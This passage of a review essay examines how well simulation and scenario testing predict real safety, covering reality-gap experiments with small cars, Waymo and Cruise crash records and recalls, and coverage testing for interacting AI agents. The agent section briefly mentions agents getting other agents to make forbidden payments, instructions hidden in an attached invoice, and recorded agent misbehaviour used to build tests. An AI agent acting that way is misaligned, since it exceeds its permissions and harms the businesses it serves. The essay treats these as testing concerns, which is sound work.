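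### Which part of the gap changes the verdict?

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the same software in four settings, replacing parts of the simulation with real parts one at a time. They again used a small car, this time with a camera and a depth sensor. The first setting was pure simulation. In the second, called "vehicle-in-the-loop", a real car drove around the room, but its software received simulated sensor data that matched its position. In the third, mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The fourth setting was entirely real.

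They compared two kinds of driving system. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. The modular system detects obstacles with the depth sensor, plans a path around them and then follows it. Both faced an easy layout with obstacles on straight sections, a hard layout with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and a layout in a room that the network had not seen in training. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road:

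| System and layout | Fully real | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, easy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

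The same simulator produced failures that did not occur in reality and missed failures that did. On the hard layout, the end-to-end system failed every simulated run but none of the real ones, while the modular system passed every simulated run but failed half the real ones. In the new room, the end-to-end system passed in simulation but failed in reality. Making the pass mark stricter or more lenient for every test would not have corrected these results.

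The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled about 30% further, and its left turns were about 45% tighter. Using a real car in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests almost eliminated these errors, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs on the hard layout. Using real images with virtual objects added corrected this result. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the obstacle scenes scored 0.21 with simulated images and 0.93 with the mixed images.

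The researchers then gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, so it no longer had to detect them. It passed all eight runs on the hard layout, in simulation and in reality. Its earlier real-world failures had therefore come from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was unrealistically clean. The large errors in the simulated dynamics did not change whether the system passed.

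This is close to the experiment the 2026 review calls for, because the researchers changed one part of the set-up and observed whether runs still passed or failed. However, there were few runs. Four of the eight real runs failed and none of the eight simulated runs did, which suggests a difference, but if the failure rates were equal, all four failures would still fall in the same group about 8% of the time. The exact match between four failures in mixed reality and four in reality is also partly luck. The researchers add that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap between simulation and reality. Vehicle dynamics would probably matter more for a loaded lorry on a wet motorway than for a toy-sized car indoors.

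### When simulators disagree

Running the same scenario in two simulators can also show that a simulator is unreliable, without a physical test. If the car passes in one and fails in the other, at least one simulator must be wrong about the real car.

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They connected each to the same system, which uses a camera and other sensors to warn a driver about pedestrians. They kept the scene simple, with a car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. An algorithm varied the speeds and the pedestrian's starting point and direction to find dangerous cases. They counted a case as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect them.

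The search exposed weaknesses in the system in both simulators, but the researchers' only consistent conclusion across the two sets of results was that the system was likely to miss pedestrians when the car travelled faster than 72 km/h. When they ran the same scenarios in both simulators, the safety violations and the movements of the car and pedestrian differed notably. An engineer with only one simulator might have spent weeks fixing a weakness that did not appear in the other.

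Borg and colleagues didn't test a real car, so their experiment can't show which simulator was more accurate. Some of the differences between the simulators' results may also have come from how they connected the system. About a fifth of the messages between Pro-SiVIC and the software were lost, so they ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They recommend using several simulators and choosing test objectives that depend less on a simulator's internal workings.

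A simulator can give different results when it runs the same test again. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites a study of two widely used open-source simulators in which such tests, called flaky tests, were a common problem. Repeating a test can show how much its results vary, but it can't remove an error that is present in every run, such as a camera model without glare.

The paper proposes combining the predictions of two simulators, called "digital siblings". This could reduce errors that affect only one of them. If each simulator independently missed 20% of real failures, both would miss only 4%. But if neither simulated glare, both would miss the failures it causes, and the second simulator would add very little. Lambertenghi, Weissl and their co-authors point out that the digital siblings' predictions were checked against a detailed simulation of a small car. Agreement among simulators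 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a physical test, especially if the simulators share models or assumptions.

### Comparing failure rates

Matching individual tests is expensive, and an assessor may care more about whether a simulator gives the right overall failure rate. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of this, which they call risk estimation fidelity. Engineers estimate the failure probability per scenario from road tests and again from simulated tests. They choose a tolerance ε and a permitted chance of error α. The simulator meets the standard if:

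Pr(|simulated estimate − road estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

The failure rates estimated from simulation and from road tests can differ for three reasons. Engineers may have run too few simulated tests or too few road tests, and running more reduces both errors. The simulator may also be biased, meaning that the true failure rate in simulation differs from the true rate on the road, and only a better simulator can reduce that gap.

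In the paper's invented example, a "failure" is a near miss. Engineers see 17 in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25%. They want 95% confidence that the estimates agree within two percentage points, so ε is 0.02 and α is 0.05. The observed difference is 0.034 − 0.0225 = 0.0115, which is within the tolerance, but both rates are uncertain. For a rate p estimated from n tests, the variance is about p(1 − p)/n:

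Road: 0.034 × 0.966 / 500 ≈ 0.0000657

Simulation: 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000 ≈ 0.0000110

The variances add up to 0.0000767, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.0088. If the difference follows a normal distribution centred on 0.0115, the probability that it lies between −0.02 and 0.02 is about 0.83. This is less than 0.95, so the simulator does not meet the standard. Nearly all of the remaining 0.17 is the probability of the more dangerous error, in which the simulator's rate is more than two percentage points below the road rate.

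The engineers then double the number of simulated tests to 4,000 and see 102 near misses, which raises the probability to 0.91. Most of the increase occurs because the new tests happen to produce a higher rate of near misses. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, the probability would have risen only to about 0.84, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. Finally, they improve the simulator and see 58 near misses in 2,000 tests, which raises the probability to just above 0.95, and the simulator passes.

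They can then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a precise-looking failure rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. But this interval is only for the failure rate in the simulator, which was allowed to differ from the road estimate by up to two percentage points, about 14 times the interval's margin of error. Running more simulations narrows the interval without providing new information about the road.

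If engineers keep adjusting a simulator until it matches the same 500 road scenarios, they may fit it to the peculiarities of that sample. Comparing it with a fresh set of road tests would be a fairer check.

Equal failure rates do not mean that the failures are the same, either. The car could fail ten times in the rain in simulation and ten times at night on the road. Zhao and colleagues therefore intend their measure to be used alongside other comparisons. They also note that it treats errors in both directions alike, although a missed hazard is usually much worse than a false alarm, and suggest that a later version could account for the difference.

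### Why rare failures are the hardest to check

The test is weakest for rare failures such as crashes, which matter most. Suppose the real system crashes in one scenario in 100,000. A sample of 500 road scenarios would have a 99.5% chance of containing no crashes. If the simulated tests also contain none, both estimated crash rates are zero, and so are their difference and its estimated variance. The calculation would therefore indicate perfect agreement with no uncertainty, even if the simulator were incapable of producing a crash.

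Part of the problem is the normal approximation, which Zhao and colleagues say no longer works when failures are rare. Another part is the fixed tolerance of two percentage points, which is reasonable for a near-miss rate of about 3% but is 2,000 times a crash rate of one in 100,000. They note that the relative error often matters more in a real safety case. But engineers would need about 9.6 million road scenarios to estimate that crash rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, so checking the simulator would require the road testing that simulation was supposed to replace.

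Failing the comparison is therefore more informative than passing it. A failure is good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample is unrepresentative, while a pass may only mean that both samples were too small to contain the important events. Zhao and colleagues say engineers also need evidence about the quality of the physical models and how the simulator was developed, and they hope to combine this evidence with test results in a future Bayesian calculation. They recommend repeating the comparison after release, when the vehicles' records begin to supply the missing road data.

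## Have robotaxis been as safe on the road as their testing implied?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Neither fact shows whether the company's tests predicted its record. A developer's cars could be safe even if its tests were uninformative, because the safety could come mainly from careful mapping, remote staff and slow expansion.

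### What a fair comparison would need

Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a forecast with the software version, the operational design domain, the coverage of each scenario category, and the expected rate of a defined outcome. Someone would then count that outcome on the road with the same software.

Suppose a developer forecasts 15 crashes with an airbag deployment in the first 50 million miles. If the forecast is right, the count would fall between 8 and 23 about 96% of the time, so 30 crashes would be strong evidence against it. A separate forecast for each type of crash would be a harder test, because the total can match the forecast even if there are more crashes at intersections than expected and fewer with cyclists.

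Rarer outcomes are harder to check. If the developer forecasts 0.5 serious-injury crashes in those 50 million miles and the software is three times as dangerous as forecast, there is still a 22% chance of seeing none.

None of the studies, crash comparisons and recall filings discussed below includes such a forecast. Developers may well make them internally, but outsiders can't check those forecasts, so the evidence on whether testing predicts safety is indirect.

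### Simulating crashes that humans had

Waymo's best-known simulation studies started from human crashes. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They put Waymo's software in the place of the driver who started the conflict, the one who had to respond to it, or each in turn, which made 91 simulations:

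| Role of the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

The first row is less impressive than it looks because many fatal crashes begin with someone speeding or running a red light, and software can avoid causing those just by obeying the rules. The second row is a better test of the software's reactions, but it has only 39 cases.

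The company later compared its software with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. This is a demanding standard, because no real driver is always attentive. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes the programme. Testers take scenarios from crash records, the company's own driving and expert judgement, and check whether the software avoids collisions at least as well as the model. In a small set of the Arizona crashes where the simulated driver had to respond, the model avoided 62.5% and the software 75%.

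These studies are evidence that the software could handle situations that had killed people. They could not be used to forecast a crash rate, because they did not include the ordinary situations that people handle well and software might not. Because they measured collisions, a car could also pass a test of this kind while breaking the law, for example by driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

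### The crash record

Waymo regularly publishes comparisons of its cars with human drivers. The latest covers about 271 million miles without a human at the wheel, through June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, and 357 fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, an 82% reduction.

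If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 95% reduction, the benchmark predicted about 58 and about three occurred. For airbag crashes, it predicted about 435 and about 78 occurred. Three is a small count, and its usual 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99% for serious crashes and between about 78% and 86% for airbag crashes.

Earlier comparisons point the same way. The first three rows below come from studies reviewed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and the last from Waymo's summary of its study by crash type:

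| Miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Published crash rates | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, all drivers | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, newer cars with driver assistance | 86% fewer property-damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
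| 56.7 million | Crash rates by type | Injury crashes down 96% at intersections, 92% with pedestrians, 82% with cyclists and 82% with motorcyclists |

Waymo's own researchers wrote most of this work, though much of it has been peer reviewed. The insurance results are a useful check because they count liability claims by other people, who have a financial reason to file them. The reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated on that research, according to Quartz (2026).

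The human benchmarks are uncertain because many minor crashes never reach the police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report crashes to the federal regulator. Researchers raise the human rate to allow for the missing crashes, so the result depends partly on how much they raise it. This should matter less for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which are harder to overlook. The benchmarks also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The reduction hardly changes in the comparison with newer cars, which partly answers the criticism about old cars.

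A more important limit is where the cars drove. According to Quartz, analysts object that the vehicles use only roads the company has mapped in advance. An older version of Waymo's safety page described its human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, so that comparison offered little evidence about freeways, where some of the most serious failures of 2026 occurred.

The total is now close to the 275 million fatality-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It doesn't complete their test, because the miles were driven over years with different software versions and Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries.

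Still, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. It is weaker evidence that scenario testing works, because Waymo also runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads before it opens a service. The crash record can't show how much each method contributed.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week.

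Waymo explained the cause in a recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, which had caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on.

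Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles received the fix between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". Waymo counted 12 related citations and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after its safety board had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

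Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, up from 19 in November, and that they had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, the defect described in the filing cannot have been the only cause.

One of the January incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also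 passed the bus during the same stop, one of them following the Waymo.

The software's first response was correct, so it could have passed a simulation that tested it alone. To reproduce the failure, testers would have to include the assistant, the video the assistant saw and the chance of a wrong answer. A coverage figure for the driving software therefore covers only part of the system that carries passengers.

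In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The total number of incidents is not public (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

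Without the total number of incidents, knowing that most came after the fix reveals little about whether it helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. At the pace NHTSA gave, the fleet drove some 18 million miles in that time, compared with about 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. If incidents split almost evenly between the two periods, the rate per mile fell by more than 80%, but if nine in ten came afterwards, it rose by about 60%. Either result is compatible with what NHTSA has said. Miles are also a crude measure here, since school buses run only on school days and the fleet's pace may have been higher than NHTSA's estimate.

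Waymo has responded that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. In an earlier statement published by Michigan Public (2025), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The company also claimed twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That record is relevant to how much harm the cars do overall, but it can't show that they stop for school buses, because crossing children are present in only a small fraction of the miles.

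In the public record, this case comes closest to showing both a test result and what happened on the road afterward. Waymo's fix for one named situation passed validation, but incidents in that situation continued. The validation may still have been correct if it covered only the priority-vehicle error and the later incidents had other causes.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on California's highways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the construction-zone incidents that followed. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones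 into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

In some cases the software had not recognised the construction zone, and in others it had given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The update improved how the software recognises construction zones, changed its priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved how it handles planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

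Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too. It said the recent encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions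 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The incursions may not have been "isolated", because the 13 that Waymo listed for the spring happened on three days, 12 of them on two. Cars with the same software that reach the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver may misread the cones and the next may read them correctly. The 13 incidents may therefore be closer to three independent observations, sometimes with several cars in danger at once.

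The lack of collisions is also only limited reassurance. For the 11 incidents in October and November, the zero-failure upper bound on the probability of a collision is about 24% per incursion at 95% confidence, and higher if the incidents were not independent. The actual probability may be far lower, but 11 incidents are too few to establish that.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, which together cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) links it to a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed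 the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

The hidden officer shows how a listed category can still contain an untested danger. A car might pass hundreds of "officer directs traffic" tests in which the officer stays visible. Testing the dangerous version requires one more parameter, the moment at which a van or another pedestrian blocks the car's view of the officer.

The school-bus and construction failures both involved conflicts between two requirements. A rule about stopping for school buses conflicted with a rule about not blocking them, and the need to stay out of a closed lane sometimes conflicted with the need to avoid another hazard. A tester could cover each requirement thoroughly on its own and never create the conflict. Coverage figures that count each parameter separately don't show whether the parameters were tested in combination.

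### Cruise and the second impact

Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, had a rarer kind of failure. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but still hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Any list of scenarios for city driving would include a pedestrian in the road, but far fewer would include one who is thrown into the vehicle's path by a collision with another car and ends up underneath it. A simulation that stops at first contact would also record only the crash and miss the later decision that made the injuries worse.

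In its recall notice that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven about five million driverless miles. At those rates, its cars had between about a 5% and 39% chance of having at least one such collision, so a clean record up to that day would have been weak evidence that the software could handle that situation.

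California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because, it said, the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, changed how its cars behave after a collision and accepted the findings of an outside law firm that criticised its leadership. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. This also limits what the public crash record can show about the industry, because the longest records come from companies whose services stayed in operation.

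### Why the failures can't be traced to the tests

Low crash rates are compatible with repeated violations. Most trips involve no school bus or closed lane, so a car can handle both badly and still have an excellent average. At the fleet's spring 2026 pace, the 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn amount to roughly one per two million miles of all its driving. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, but the recall filings include neither the number of freeway miles nor a human rate for the same mistake. The cars did poorly by any standard in one kind of event, since Waymo had already recalled the fleet for it.

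At least three explanations fit that second round of failures. Waymo may have tested too few kinds of closure, a coverage gap that would call for more scenarios. It may have tested the right kinds in a simulator where the cones were easier to see than on a real freeway at night. That would be a reality gap, like those in the experiments with small cars, and would call for a better simulator. Or the tests may have revealed some remaining risk that the company judged acceptable, in which case the question is who decides how much risk is acceptable.

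Distinguishing them would require the company's test records. The recall filings give causes, dates and vehicle counts, but not the scenario categories, the number of tests in each or the simulated failure rates. Some failures may also depend on conditions outside any single car, as when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped at intersections.

Before California lifts the restriction, Waymo will have to prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This requirement is closer to a scenario argument than to a crash average. The department has set no public timetable. If it published the evidence it accepts and the number of incursions in the months after service resumes, outsiders could for the first time compare a claim about named situations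 with what happened afterward.

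## What would scenarios and coverage be for interacting AI agents?

The first three premises of a coverage argument (a correct domain description, a complete list of scenario categories and enough tests in each) apply to AI agents almost word for word. Vehicle engineers have databases, metrics and standards to support these premises, but for interacting agents there are only proposals and a few small experiments. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing of an agent is enough.

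Suppose an airline uses software agents to change customers' seats, and two agents serving different customers try to assign the same seat within a second of each other. "Double booking" would be a scenario category, like the cut-in. A concrete scenario would specify the customers' messages, the language models, the delay between the two requests and the number of free seats. Even then, a language model may answer the same message differently each time. Each concrete scenario therefore has its own failure probability, and testers can learn little about it from one clean run.

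### What the operating domain has to state

For interacting agents, the operational design domain has to describe the other agents and everything they share. Take a purchasing agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents:

| Element of the domain | Example | Situation that a vaguer statement could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Buys office supplies, up to €5,000 per order | A colleague asks it to sign a service contract |
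| Tools and permissions | Can read the budget and place orders, but not change bank details | It asks another agent to change them |
| Other agents and who controls them | The company's finance agent, and sales agents of approved suppliers | A supplier switches its agent to a new model overnight |
| Channels between agents | Written offers through one messaging system | An attached invoice contains instructions |
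| Shared resources | One budget for four purchasing agents | Two agents spend the same last €3,000 |
| Human oversight | A manager approves orders above €1,000 | Forty requests for approval arrive at once |
| Duration | At most 50 messages or two days per negotiation | The agent relies on a price from last month |

Published proposals supply some of these elements. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) suggested extending the operational design domain from driving to AI systems in general. Her version has five categories: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (from training data to the user interface), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Developers would define the domain in these terms, then look for hazards within it. The "agents" in this scheme are people,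 such as users and data labellers, so it has no entry for other AI agents.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, come closer to the table. Their domain for language model agents has five dimensions: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can detect, the context (such as time of day), the rules on authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. They add an "autonomy envelope", which sets the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may work before a checkpoint. In their example, a care robot must visit three rooms, one of which is closed for a clinical procedure. The software blocks the visit to that room and allows the rest of the plan.

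Checking the boundary during operation makes the first premise easier to defend, because the software can stop an agent that leaves the described domain if it detects that the agent has left. The proposal is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it calls the extension to several agents "the most important unfinished business" in its field.

### Do general-purpose agents have a boundary?

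*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, such as an airline assistant that can only look up tickets and give refunds, from general-purpose agents, which have broadly useful tools and an open-ended set of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use in open-ended domains. A coverage percentage for a general-purpose agent would therefore have no agreed total to divide by.

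Khlaaf accepts that evaluating a general model without a defined domain is intractable, and concludes that assessors should assess risk separately for each intended application. She points to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws a similar lesson from genome editing and nanoscience, where experts found it hard to set risk thresholds for a technology before anyone had chosen a use for it.

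This is a good answer for the airline's assistant, but it doesn't help much with a personal assistant sold on doing whatever its owner asks. The deployer can create an artificial boundary by limiting such an assistant's tools, but that boundary is weak if one of the tools is a web browser or a command line. Other agents can be tools too. If the purchasing agent can't make payments but can write to a finance agent that can, it may still be able to cause a payment. Permissions therefore have to be worked out for the whole group, including what each agent can get the others to do.

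The objection holds for coverage claims about a general-purpose agent. It is weaker against a claim about one deployment with named tasks, tools and partners, as long as nobody reuses the result for a different deployment.

### Finding scenarios in agent logs

Agents can leave detailed records of their work. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by a team from BMW and Amazon Web Services, uses a common software format, OpenTelemetry, for these records. Each "trace" covers a user's message and the agent's response, and is made up of "spans". A span records one operation, such as a call to the language model or a tool, with its name, start and end times, and other details. A shared number links all the traces from one conversation.

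Engineers could process these records much as they process recorded traffic:

| Step | Driving | Interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Positions and speeds of nearby vehicles | Messages and tool calls, with their times |
| Label | "Changing lane" | "Requests a seat", "hands over", "refuses" |
| Search | A vehicle changes lane and becomes the leader | Two agents request the same seat within two seconds |
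| Describe in numbers | Gap, speeds, duration | Delay between requests, number of free seats |
| Measure exposure | Cut-ins per hour | Double bookings per thousand conversations |

Double booking is easy to find because tool calls have exact times and contents. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for events that are harder to define, using 252,557 sessions of two AI assistants, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour, such as repeating a failed command without changing it, in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a search pattern based on tool errors, the contents of calls and the order of events, and a cheaper model checks the matches. On average, a successful request took about 128,000 session scans and produced 706 candidates and 40 test cases.

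Two human annotators both confirmed the behaviour in 84 of 100 sampled cases. That figure doesn't count events the search missed. Min and colleagues also exclude behaviours that leave no searchable signal, because having a model or a person read every session would cost too much.

Each test gives a new model the record up to just before the old model misbehaved, and grades only the new model's next turn. Nine leading models passed 26.7% of the tests on average. Every test comes from a situation in which another model went wrong, so the 73% failure rate doesn't estimate how often these models would fail in use. The search also stops after 50 cases by default, so the number of test cases doesn't measure exposure.

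Once the new model gives a different answer from the one in a recorded conversation, the other agent's recorded replies no longer fit. Grading a single turn avoids this problem. Replayed traffic has the same problem, but it is worse when agents interact. Nearby cars may drive much as before after a small change in braking, but one changed sentence can alter the course of a negotiation.

The comparison with trajectories breaks down in three places.

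**Language has no agreed physical parameters.** Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, show what engineers can do when they have such parameters. They derive the operating domain from recorded conditions, each of which is a point x_i with numerical coordinates such as speed and altitude. A new condition x has an affinity α_i(x) to each recorded point, which is close to 1 nearby and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall affinity is:

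α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x))

If a new condition has affinities of 0.61 and 0.14 to two recorded points, the total is 1 − 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the condition counts as inside the domain.

This works because similar speeds usually have similar effects. But nearly identical texts can have opposite effects, as with "pay the invoice" and "don't pay the invoice." Software can convert texts into numbers and group similar ones, but the result depends on the conversion and on who interprets the groups. In one example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), software sorted the final answers of an access-control system into one group of 58, one of 37 and three single answers, and the analysts treated the three as negligible. That may be reasonable for improving typical performance, but a safety tester would want to read those three first.

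**Intentions are hidden.** A driver's intentions are hidden too, but a car that is about to cut in has to move sideways first. A sales agent that offers a discount may be making a concession or preparing to make a worse demand, and its message can be identical in both cases. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes methods that split the record of a multi-agent system into one part per agent, then combine a judgement of each part with the wider context. This may reveal odd behaviour, but the tester still has to infer the motive. If another company runs the second agent, the tester may not have that agent's part of the record.

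**New deployments have no logs.** A new group of agents would produce its first realistic logs only after release, too late to justify that release. Developers could borrow logs from a similar service, but those may omit whatever is new about the deployment. Logs are also difficult to share. Min and colleagues do not release their sessions, and Kohl and colleagues note that tools for recording agents follow only basic conventions for structure and names.

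### Coverage of a workflow's structure

Developers without logs still have the program, which often defines the agents, their tools and who can hand work to whom. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, turn these definitions into a graph:

G = (V_A, V_T, E_allow, E_restrict, E_del)

V_A is the set of agents and V_T is the set of tools. E_allow contains the agent-tool pairs where the agent may use the tool, and E_restrict contains the pairs where it may not. E_del contains the pairs of agents where the first can delegate to the second. Agents count only if a conversation can reach them from the starting agent.

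Every reachable agent and every connection between reachable parts of the graph creates an obligation, which is something that at least one test has to show. Their main example is an airline customer-service program from OpenAI's software kit for building agents. A triage agent receives each request and passes it to an FAQ agent, which can look up answers, or to a seat-booking agent, which can change seats. Both can pass the customer back. The four criteria produce 13 obligations:

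| Criterion | What a test has to show | Obligations in the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| C1, agent coverage | The agent takes part | 3: triage, FAQ, seat booking |
| C2, allowed-tool coverage | The agent uses a tool it is allowed to use | 2: FAQ agent with the lookup tool, seat-booking agent with the seat tool |
| C3, restricted-tool coverage | Explicit evidence about a forbidden tool, such as a refusal, a block or an attempted call | 4: triage agent with either tool, FAQ agent with the seat tool, seat-booking agent with the lookup tool |
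| C4, delegation coverage | One agent hands over to another | 4: triage to each specialist, and each specialist back to triage |

Coverage for each criterion is the percentage of its obligations that the tests have shown. If tests show two of the four restricted-tool obligations, C3 coverage is 50%. The absence of a forbidden call does not count on its own because the test may not have given the agent a reason to make one. For example, a customer who only asks about baggage gives the FAQ agent no reason to change a seat.

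To create a test, a language model writes a customer message that should trigger one obligation without naming the agent or tool. The software runs the message and checks the record for the required event. If the event is missing, the model tries again, up to five attempts in total. In another workflow, an assistant was supposed to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-language agent. It answered the first three messages itself and handed the customer over only after the fourth, which suggested connecting the customer with someone who could help in Spanish.

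That delegation counts as covered. The result shows that the handover can happen, but three of the four requests didn't produce it, so we can infer little from this about how reliably real customers would reach the Spanish-language agent.

### Results from ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten workflows with 49 agents, 47 tools and a stated total of 403 obligations. The paper's summary and its detailed results give different figures:

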